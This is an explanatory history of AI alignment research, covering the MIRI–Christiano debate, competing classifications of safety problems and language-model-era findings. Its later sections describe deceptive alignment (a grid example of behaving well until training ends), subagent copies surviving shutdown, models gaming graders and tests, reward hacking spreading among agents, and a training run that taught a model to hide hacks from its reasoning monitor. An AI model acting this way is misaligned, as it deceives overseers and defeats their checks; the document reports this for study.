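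Soares replied that he would restate the third step to be about choices that look small early on but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He thought most serious flaws were more likely to leave a system that did not work, or one that its makers could see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time, than to end in catastrophe. The revised step is easier to believe, but it leads to catastrophe only if those makers, or a competitor, go ahead anyway.

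Dewey doubted that MIRI's theories would apply to the first advanced systems, and put the chance that they would at 25%, with a question mark. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete description of an AI, derived from axioms, to explain or fix a fault in a real one. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent built on Solomonoff's theory of learning, which did not seem to have been useful in practice. Theories of this kind might also require too much computation, or use concepts that do not fit neural networks. Soares thought AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories do help people design and understand systems. The historical record could support a wide range of estimates, depending on which precedents one chose.

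Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers advocated the work, though he gave this concern no separate probability. He did not think MIRI's unusual style could explain the lack of interest, because researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including corrigibility. His view of MIRI's work in philosophical decision theory weakened this argument. He believed that work was a very significant advance, mainly because the few philosophers he knew to have evaluated it seriously thought so, yet it too had won few advocates in its field. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, but said he had no comparable expert endorsement of the work on AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had argued in 2016 that a non-profit was useful because it could do research that suited neither companies' need for profit nor academics' need to publish. On that view, one would expect few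 academic advocates even if the research were good.

These two doubts led Dewey to estimate about a 20% chance that mature research on agent design would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did relatively little other alignment research. He then had to consider what that other research might achieve.

### Christiano's alternative

Dewey was 75% confident, again with a question mark, that other research was more promising. He was thinking mainly of one idea of Christiano's. Most AI systems learn how to make decisions as a by-product of learning to predict something or to earn a reward. Christiano wanted to train the reasoning itself, using examples from people and their approval or disapproval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to consult people when a situation was unfamiliar or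 when it was unsure what they would approve of.

People are slow, and they cannot directly judge everything a more capable system does. Christiano proposed training AIs in stages to address this. A person spends an hour on a task and trains an AI to do it in milliseconds. At one millisecond per task, the AI can do 3.6 million such tasks in the next hour, so it can help the person answer a harder question if they can break that question into tasks of this kind. That answer is used to train a more capable AI, and the process repeats. Christiano hoped this would produce a series of increasingly intelligent systems that still reasoned in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

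He did not think such a system needed a perfect picture of human values. Even with a vague one, it would know that its users would not approve of being killed. A system that was roughly right would ask people what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, which would give them the chance to correct its remaining mistakes.

The question about π shows why the two programmes involve different problems. Under Christiano's plan, a system could learn to answer "about one in ten" because people reason that way. Researchers would need to find out whether the system stays reliable on questions nobody checks, whether people can break every hard task into steps they can judge, and whether small errors build up from one system to the next. MIRI wanted to know why "one in ten" is the right answer. If a neural network merely learns to give that answer, the network still contains the part that nobody understands.

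Dewey put the chance that MIRI's research would help by itself at 20%, and lowered it to about 10% to account for Christiano's plan. He was 75% confident that Christiano's research was more promising, but MIRI's could still add something. If he had been 75% confident that Christiano's plan would make MIRI's research unnecessary, his estimate would have fallen to 5%. He considered 10% enough to justify some support, since other funders were likely to neglect the work, but he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to do more of it.

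Bensinger replied to a comment on Dewey's post by quoting Christiano's earlier, starker description of his disagreement with MIRI. Christiano gave his approach roughly even odds of working, while MIRI thought it obviously would not. Christiano wanted to try the easier approaches thoroughly before asking the field to unite behind a very hard one. Bensinger added that MIRI did not accept that Christiano's approach was easier.

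Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had studied both programmes, suspected that Christiano's looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Christiano partly agreed, but said his proposals were easier to criticise because they had reached the stage of actual code. He also thought that many of his difficulties would come up in MIRI's programme, since its idealised learners had reliability problems like those of machine learning. Dai also objected that if human overseers forbade a dangerous technique, their AI might lose out to one whose makers allowed it.

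Another comment pointed out that all four advisers in the 2016 review either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Steinhardt answered that he was quite critical of deep learning, and that he could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun by following MIRI's approach. Simple ignorance of MIRI's work is therefore unlikely to explain the verdict, though people who leave a programme are not representative of everyone who understands it.

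### What evidence could settle

Dewey named one test of MIRI's theories that people could have run at the time. If the theories could diagnose faults in a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, he would think them more likely to apply to later systems. AlphaGo faced a form of logical uncertainty because it had to estimate the results of calculations too long to finish. The backflip experiment of 2017 was modest evidence in Christiano's favour, but people had judged the robot's movements and not its reasoning.

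No experiment in 2017 could show what the first very capable systems would be like. Soares agreed with the advisers that, by default, people would probably have no principled understanding of how such systems reasoned, but he thought this made alignment much harder than they believed. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI came first, and mentioned the field's move from expert systems (programs built on rules supplied by specialists) to deep learning. This makes Dewey's 25% a much weaker objection, because Dewey was estimating whether MIRI's theories would fit the AI that was coming, while MIRI wanted to encourage designs that the theories would fit.

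It was also impossible to check whether dangerous faults would become apparent in time. Dewey expected at least some informative failures in earlier systems, which could reveal a need for MIRI's theories while there was still time to act. As in the 2013 conversation, much depended on how gradual progress would be. One reader thought a sudden jump would make MIRI's approach more valuable. Another replied that even during slow progress, a misaligned AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win. A third thought competition between many AIs would make waiting less attractive, so some might act early and be caught.

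Deep learning went on to produce the leading AI systems, and the advisers had thought MIRI's work least likely to help in that case. People still disagreed about how hard such systems are to align. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether MIRI's researchers should think the task easier now that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, follows instructions and respects moral limits fairly well. That behaviour is some evidence for Christiano's side, but people can still check much of what GPT-4 does, and MIRI worried most about systems whose behaviour people could no longer check. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the interviewers noted that many of his disagreements with MIRI were "messy" and that nobody had yet made them precise.

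### Larger grants and MIRI's change of course

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of "logical induction", the result that MIRI had not yet written up in 2016. MIRI had reached it by combining the aims of two of the papers that had disappointed the reviewers. "Inductive Coherence" dealt with respecting logical relations, and the delayed-feedback paper dealt with learning from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Soares did not find either paper particularly compelling on its own, and the simple methods for the two tasks had conflicted with each other.

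The new reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Dewey had been troubled by the lack of such an advocate. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but now saw a more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. In 2016, a critic had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. The critic lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

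In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the arguments for and against much as before, and it left the amount to a committee that advised it on grants related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The three grants came to about $6.9 million. They are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to rank MIRI's problems first, because a funder can justify supporting research it expects to fail if there is a small chance of a very large benefit.

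By then MIRI had changed its programme. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on new alignment research that involved much more engineering. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained MIRI's decision to keep new results private by default, which made its work even harder for outsiders to judge. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. It had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Two months later MIRI (2024) reported that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, after considering whether to redirect the team's research or help it become independent. MIRI continued a smaller amount of alignment research and set up a team to work on technical questions of governance. In 2026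 it was campaigning for a halt to AI development.

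## Competing classifications of the field, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 researchers had many lists of safety problems, and some researchers began to ask how the problems fitted together. Over the next four years they proposed at least six general classification schemes. These cover many of the same problems but divide them on different principles, so a problem that makes up a whole class in one scheme may not fit clearly into any single class in another.

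### Specification, robustness and assurance

In DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds paper, Leike and colleagues sorted safety problems into two classes, specification and robustness. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini added a third, assurance, in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, as Vika announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018).

Suppose a company tells its delivery drone only to minimise delivery time, and the drone takes a short cut at head height through a playground. The company has specified the wrong goal. If the goal is right but the drone mistakes a snow-covered pond for a landing pad, the drone is not robust. Assurance concerns whether the company can monitor and correct the drone, for example by finding out why it has turned round over a motorway and bringing it home. Even a drone with the right goal and steady behaviour poses an assurance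 problem if nobody can tell that it has both. Adding assurance as a class also made room for interpretability, which the gridworlds had left out.

Rudner and Toner (2021) used the same three classes in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They defined specification as conveying to a system exactly what its designers want it to do. This is fairly easy when the system has to pick out the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light, but many other tasks are hard to describe in precise mathematical language.

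DeepMind's next agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), assumed that a system with enough capacity and the right training could learn its users' intentions from data accurately enough to avoid specification problems in practice. If so, one method might deal with several of the gridworld problems at once. Someone would still have to confirm that a particular system had learned the right intentions, which is a question of assurance.

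### A list compiled from other lists

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) looked for problems that recurred across existing agendas. They compared both of MIRI's agendas with those of the Future of Life Institute, the *Concrete Problems* group, DeepMind and a group at Berkeley. They also inferred the interests of three more institutions from recent papers.

Everitt and colleagues reported seven clusters of problems. Value specification is the problem of giving an AGI the right goals, and reliability is the problem of making sure it keeps them. Corrigibility means that an AGI cooperates when people try to fix it, and security means that it withstands attackers. Safe learning means avoiding fatal mistakes during training. Intelligibility means that people can understand the system's decisions. The last cluster, societal consequences, includes effects on law, the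 economy, politics and war. They said that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to cover this cluster.

Some of these problems, such as safe learning, had become concrete enough for experiments. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent makes about a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff. In a 2017 experiment that Everitt and colleagues describe, researchers trained a second network on human examples to recognise and block such actions. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

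The comparison also showed that groups were studying related problems under different names. MIRI's error-tolerant design, for instance, was close to DeepMind's safe interruptibility. Other matches were looser. Everitt and colleagues paired MIRI's highly reliable agent design with DeepMind's self-modification problem, but MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of reasoning, while DeepMind had built a small test on a grid.

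A list compiled in this way favours problems that several groups have already noticed, so Everitt and colleagues added some that had received less attention. One was that an AGI might create subagents, such as copies of itself on other machines, to help with its task. Shutting down the original would not necessarily stop the copies, which could spread by making more copies. Everitt and colleagues admitted that such problems may seem esoteric, but argued that unforeseen errors often cause the biggest risks, and that the most serious safety problem might be one that nobody had thought of yet.

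### Alignment as trying to help

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, proposed a much narrower category. He called an AI A aligned with its operator H if:

*A is trying to do what H wants it to do.*

He compared such an AI to a human assistant who tries to do what H wants but may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect. If she buys apples because she thinks H likes them, she is still aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning more about H would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one. By the same reasoning, a machine that hands Yudkowsky's Fred the wrong box is aligned if it believes the diamond is inside.

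Christiano's definition left out much of what other people called alignment. An aligned AI would try to work out what is right, but he did not count whether it succeeded as part of the problem. He also left out confinement. He had earlier used Bostrom's term "the control problem", which covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box. He now used "alignment" to mean preventing that difference. He thought that many of the problems he excluded were much less urgent and would need totally different techniques. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave the idea the more specific name "intent alignment".

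Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought it a mistake to assume that a system wants whatever its designers trained it to maximise. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not generally aim for it. He found "what H wants" even harder to define.

His definition separates a system's motivation from its competence. In an online discussion, one reader liked the separation but objected to the order of priority that came with it, because it classed some problems the reader considered urgent as matters of competence. These included helping people understand their values and protecting those values from manipulation. A well-meaning AI could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or sincerely offer them arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Supporters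 answered that a well-motivated system would probably realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid drastic actions until they did. The reader agreed that it would realise this, but thought that actually helping would be much harder.

Another critic doubted that anyone could draw the line between motivation and competence. The kitchen robot that misreads Marta's cake habit is trying to give her what she wants, so Christiano would call it aligned. But if its assumptions about people were so poor that it was wrong about nearly everything she wants, its behaviour might look just like that of a robot pursuing an unrelated goal. Christiano could reply that a well-motivated robot would ask her about important matters, though he accepted that it might misjudge when to ask.

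### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave "trying" a more exact meaning for one kind of system. It defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

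Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network for ones that score well on what Hubinger and colleagues called the base objective, such as a reward function. This search may find a network that itself searches through plans, using an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. The programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training.

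A system's aim can therefore depart from what people want in two places. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intention, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

For example, programmers might reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze when every door in training is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first would go to the door and the second to the chair. *Concrete Problems* would have called this distributional shift, but the robot in its example failed in new conditions because it did not know what to do, whereas the agent that heads for the chair is still good at navigating mazes.

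The most worrying case was what Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid five times. The programmers want it to reach corner A, but it aims to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training. If the agent goes to B in either, the training process permanently changes its aim to A. The agent knows all of this, including that nobody will change its aim after the second run.

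| Plan | Run 1 (training) | Run 2 (training) | Run 3 (use) | Run 4 (use) | Run 5 (use) | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

The agent achieves more of its own aim if it behaves perfectly in training than if it pursues that aim openly from the start. The two plans would tie if there were only one run after training, so deception becomes more advantageous the longer a system is in use. Hubinger and colleagues proposed three conditions for such deception. The system's aim must extend beyond its next modification, it must understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

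The grid is a thought experiment, and Hubinger and colleagues said that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. Their division applies only to systems that search through options, because a network that never does so has no mesa-objective and therefore no inner alignment problem in their sense. Such a network may still behave badly in a new setting. They suggested that designers might avoid the inner problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising.

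### One person or many, one system or many

Christiano's definition mentions one operator and one AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought that concentrating on this case could be misleading. They were concerned with human extinction, and they described people as delegating to AI systems. They classified delegation by the number of people, then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution acting as a unit, hands a task to one system. The other types are single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi.

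For each type of delegation from humans to AI systems, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (2020) distinguishes three human abilities: understanding what a system will do (comprehension), telling it what to do (instruction), and regaining control when those means fail (control). A company that gives its drone a route is instructing it, and one that cuts the drone's power is exercising control.

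Critch and Krueger argued that single/single delegation would not last long. If a laboratory built a powerful system that did what the laboratory wanted, outsiders would want a share in controlling it. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, since they might not have planned for success. They would also have reasons to sell copies, and rival groups would try to build their own systems. Many people would then be delegating to many systems, even if the single/single problem had been solved.

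Their example of what can go wrong is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing parties using trading algorithms. The crash might still have happened even if each algorithm had followed its owner's instructions.

They also gave the case for optimism. Scientists discovered in 1973 that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and only 14 years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. People might manage powerful AI in the same way, without technical research on multi/multi delegation. Critch and Krueger did not predict whether this would happen, but argued that it was wise to think about the technical problems before society became unstable enough to need the solutions.

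"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes 29 research directions without ranking them. Twelve concern single/single delegation and only four multi/multi. The classification is therefore better evidence of what Critch and Krueger thought others had neglected than of where they had research to propose.

### Four layers of protection

In September 2021 Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a successor to *Concrete Problems*, which Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written. *Unsolved Problems* urged researchers to start early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

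Hendrycks and colleagues divided research by the protection it offers. Robustness research helps systems withstand unusual events and attacks. Monitoring helps people detect dangers, including misuse and abilities nobody knew a model had. Alignment gives systems good objectives and gets them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety uses machine learning to make a system's surroundings less dangerous, for example by finding flaws in ordinary software or improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that although nuclear weapons were a dependable technology during the Cold War, misunderstandings still brought the world close to catastrophe.

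Some of these problems had hardly existed in 2016. Larger versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic that smaller ones could not, though nobody had explicitly trained them to. Users of another model discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (software for making video games) to their requests markedly improved its pictures. Developers can miss dangerous abilities in the same way.

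Hendrycks and colleagues used "alignment" much more broadly than Christiano did. They included working out what human values are, and suggested building systems that could compete in a philosophy olympiad as a step towards that. They also discussed whether the companies that set a system's goals serve the public interest. Christiano had deliberately left such questions out, so two researchers who both said they worked on alignment might have been studying very different problems.

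The flash crash also appears in this paper, but under robustness, as an example of automated systems overreacting to unusual conditions. Critch and Krueger had used it to show how systems with different owners interact. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different research. Researchers who see a robustness problem will test a trading program against extreme markets, while those who see an interaction problem will study many programs trading with one another, since each may pass its own test and still contribute to a crash.

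Hendrycks and colleagues compared their four areas to slices of Swiss cheese, which together block a hazard because their holes are in different places. If each of four layers lets through one hazard in ten, and the holes are unrelated, only one hazard in 10,000 gets past them all. They called the Swiss cheese model highly simplified. It is least reliable when the hazard is a system that can look for the holes.

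### One fault in all six schemes

Suppose a company trains a model to write software. Contractors grade each program by reading it and running a few tests, deducting marks for any errors they find. The model learns to write programs that intercept and discard error messages. Its grades rise, but its programs contain as many faults as before. The table shows where this case would go in each scheme.

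| Scheme | Where the case belongs | One place or several |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's three areas | Specification, because the grades reward programs that look right; assurance, because the graders cannot detect the faults | Split in two |
| Everitt and colleagues | Value specification, because the reward no longer measures good work; intelligibility, because the graders do not understand what the model has done | Split in two |
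| Christiano | Misalignment, if the model is trying to mislead the graders; lack of competence, if it thinks the company wants fewer error messages | One place, once someone knows the motive |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Outer alignment, if the model wants high grades and hiding faults earns them; inner alignment, if it hides them to protect another aim | One place, once someone knows the cause |
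| Critch and Krueger | Single/single delegation, as a failure of comprehension and instruction, and perhaps of control | One place by number, split by ability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Monitoring, under honest outputs and under hidden abilities; alignment, under gaming a measure of success; robustness, because the reward should withstand attempts to exploit it | Split across three areas |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the case more closely than the other schemes do, but they also split it the most. They wrote that advanced systems might become deceptive "not out of malice" but because deception helps them win human approval. They gave two precedents: an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored and played dead until it was over, and Volkswagen cars designed to evade emissions monitors. But they placed covert behaviour in the area of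 monitoring and the flaws of approval as a measure in the area of alignment, so a team that took on only one of their four areas would be working on part of the problem.

The split by cause matters more in practice because it affects which remedies could work. If the model hides faults because doing so earns better grades, better grading should help. Everitt and colleagues report that a system has far less incentive to corrupt its reward when people can check the data behind that reward against several sources. Here, the company could compare the contractors' marks with customers' bug reports. If the model is deceptively aligned, better grading may only teach it to produce good programs until training ends.

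The company cannot tell from the programs which kind of model it has. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. If nothing else turns on the lamp, an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the light will behave identically. The company would need evidence about what happens inside the model to use either the division between outer and inner alignment or Christiano's division between motive and competence. DeepMind's scheme puts the search for such evidence in a separate category, but it explains less about why the model went wrong.

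### Taking stock in 2022

In 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that there was no good source on who was working on what, despite a clear need for one. They spent about 75 hours on the survey, and Larsen wrote most of it. They expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them, citing Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one.

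Their title refers to both what people were doing and why, and readers needed both because the name of a problem often did not reveal why someone was working on it. In the online discussion, a member of DeepMind's safety team described its research but warned that these were things particular people did and might not represent the team's views, so readers could not assume that even one laboratory had a single agenda.

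Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* sorted research by its motivation. Some work addresses a particular threat model, such as a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. Some is part of a plan for building a safe AGI, such as debate. Some seems useful whatever the threat turns out to be, and some aims to clarify basic concepts. This classification makes the reasons for the research explicit, but it has to change whenever researchers change their minds about the threats. Nanda later marked the draft as partly abandoned and "extremely out of date".

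Soares also reviewed other people's plans in 2022 and argued that most of them missed the hard parts of alignment. He expected that at some point a system's abilities would extend to new situations much better than its good behaviour did. Hubinger and colleagues had described a small version of this in the maze with the blue door. Soares treated it as the central difficulty and judged the plans by whether they addressed it. That standard matters less to a researcher who expects gradual progress. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had disagreed in 2013 about whether progress would be gradual.

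### Whether the field was pre-paradigmatic

Many researchers called the field pre-paradigmatic. *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives several reasons for this view. Researchers disagree about the core problems and the main threat models. Some expect AI systems to seize power, while others expect people to lose control gradually. Some researchers see little use in one another's agendas. Researchers also abandon ideas that once seemed solid. For example, Alex Turner was the main author of a mathematical result on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources. He now considers his theorem a poor way to think about the problem.

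Another sign is that readers of alignment research around 2021 often had to recall which school an author belonged to before they could see where a new paper fit in the field. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute, a trained reader can usually do this without knowing who wrote the paper. If a paper proves that a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, for instance, the reader knows why that matters.

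The existence of six classifications is weaker evidence, because a field can use several without harm. Doctors sort diseases by organ, by cause and by the age of the patient, and they can translate between these arrangements because they largely agree about what the diseases are. The schemes for AI safety, however, depended on unsettled theories. If neural networks turned out to contain nothing like a mesa-objective, Hubinger and colleagues' class of inner alignment problems would be empty, and researchers would have to describe the agent that prefers red chairs in some other way.

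Despite this disagreement, researchers generally agreed on a cluster of phenomena and problems that needed a paradigm, according to Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*. Everitt and colleagues' survey supports this, since the same problems kept appearing in agendas from groups with very different methods.

Some researchers doubted that a single paradigm would be good for the field. Kuhn's examples come mostly from sciences that explain natural phenomena, whereas alignment researchers want to make something work. Engineers often solve the same problem in several ways. A programmer can make a computer repeat a task by writing a loop or a procedure that calls itself, and requiring everyone to describe one in terms of the other would be a nuisance.

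Settling on a paradigm too soon also carried risks. If everyone studied agency in the hope that fully understanding it would make alignment easy, that understanding might take decades. Researchers who all adopted one definition of the problem might make steady progress on the wrong problem. One proposal was to separate three questions: what kind of AI people will build, what it would mean for that AI to behave well, and how to make it do so. Researchers could then hold different answers to each and state which ones their work assumed. Another proposal was that researchers in a healthy field should be able to form a paradigm, find its faults and replace it, perhaps many times.

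These are good arguments against requiring everyone to share one theory, but engineers who use different designs still share ways of testing them. The same inspector can check whether a cable bridge or an arch bridge will carry its traffic. *AI Safety is Challenging* describes a field without such shared tests. Its example is Christiano and colleagues' method of learning from human feedback. Developers later used the method to make the chatbot ChatGPT safer, but researchers still disagree about whether its overall effect on safety is good, because it might also make a deceptive model harder to spot.

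## How language models changed the list of problems, 2022 to 2026

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind had to build small grid worlds, with tasks such as avoiding lava or watering tomatoes, to study how a program misbehaves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a browser could observe misbehaviour in a far more capable system. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Groups that had each built their own toy examples could now test their ideas on the same system, and other groups could repeat the tests.

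How much researchers can test depends on their access to a model. Anyone can send requests to a commercial model. Researchers who download an open-weight model can also examine its inner workings and retrain it. Only the company that trained a commercial model can study how it came to behave as it does, because only the company has the training data. Researchers also share models with deliberate faults, which they call model organisms, much as biologists share strains of fruit fly. The *Alignment Science Blog* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists an open-source copy of a model organism that Anthropic's researchers had built for an exercise in finding hidden flaws.

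*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) called large language models a paradigm shift within machine learning. But studying the same object does not by itself give a field a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. In his account, early researchers of electricity could all observe the same sparks and still divided into schools.

### Four agendas for the new systems

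Two groups of mostly academic researchers and two companies published broad accounts of the problems between 2023 and 2025. In *AI Alignment* (2023), Ji, Qiu and colleagues surveyed the research as a cycle in which "forward alignment" trains a system to meet a set of requirements, and "backward alignment" tests the trained system, sets rules for its use and revises the requirements for the next round. Anwar and colleagues described 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a graduate thesis. They wanted to show that academics could still contribute without a company's resources.

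*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. Anthropic compiled its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), which it called a "tasting menu", by asking members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they thought important and then sorting the answers.

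| Agenda | Principle of division | Main headings | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Stage in the cycle of training and checking | Learning from feedback; learning under distribution shift; assurance; governance | Malicious use and races between developers, which they place at the edge of alignment |
| Anwar and colleagues | Kind of work needed | Scientific understanding; development and deployment methods; sociotechnical challenges | Speculative dangers, systems other than language models, agent foundations, provable safety |
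| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, means harm | Misuse; misalignment | Accidental mistakes, harms from the interaction of many parties, governance, new risks from superintelligence |
| Anthropic | None in advance | Evaluating capabilities; evaluating alignment; model cognition; AI control; scalable oversight; adversarial robustness; unlearning; governance of many agents | Whose values a system should follow, law, effects on jobs |

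All four agendas cover oversight of work that people cannot easily judge, interpretability, tests of what models can and will do, and defences against people who try to make a model misbehave. The academic agendas also cover whose values a model should follow and how governments should regulate it. Anwar and colleagues criticised earlier company agendas for concentrating on the research each company was championing. That criticism applies less to Anthropic's list, because it includes many problems the company would like others to take up. But Anthropic asked what research AI developers would find useful, and a regulator or a trade union would have asked for other things.

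Papers that use the same headings also disagree about what alignment means, as the example of the kitchen robot that misreads Marta's cake habit shows. Anwar and colleagues adopt Christiano's definition and take the developer's intention as the one that matters, so they would probably call the robot aligned. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, so they would probably class the robot's error as a mistake, a category they leave to ordinary safety engineering. For Ji and colleagues, who want systems to follow human intentions and values, the robot has an alignment problem because it learned the wrong thing from human behaviour.

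### Reward hacking

Of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, reward hacking has changed least in name and definition. Language models do it mostly when they write software. A model may rewrite the tests for its program, or write code that detects a test and prints the expected answer. Researchers had mainly studied reward hacking as a trait of individual models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether models pick it up from one another.

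Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could hand in correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents running on one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

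A third of the team agents also cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had no cheats to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

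Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the cheat was approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

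Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that correct code fails. The same cheat spread much further with an "accepted" label, which fits the first explanation. Vaid also looked inside an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it had registered permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed, agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this adds only a little support for the first explanation. The second explanation better accounts for why agents also copied rejected cheats, which still contain code that works.

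The results varied between models and tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. A developer who tests a model alone could still miss behaviour that appears only in groups. Critch and Krueger had made the same point about trading programs.

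Training can also teach a model to conceal its reward hacking. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader may find a plan to cheat there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of a released model. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

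In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 that using a monitor to train a system may teach it to hide bad behaviour. Google therefore does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

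### Scalable oversight and distributional shift

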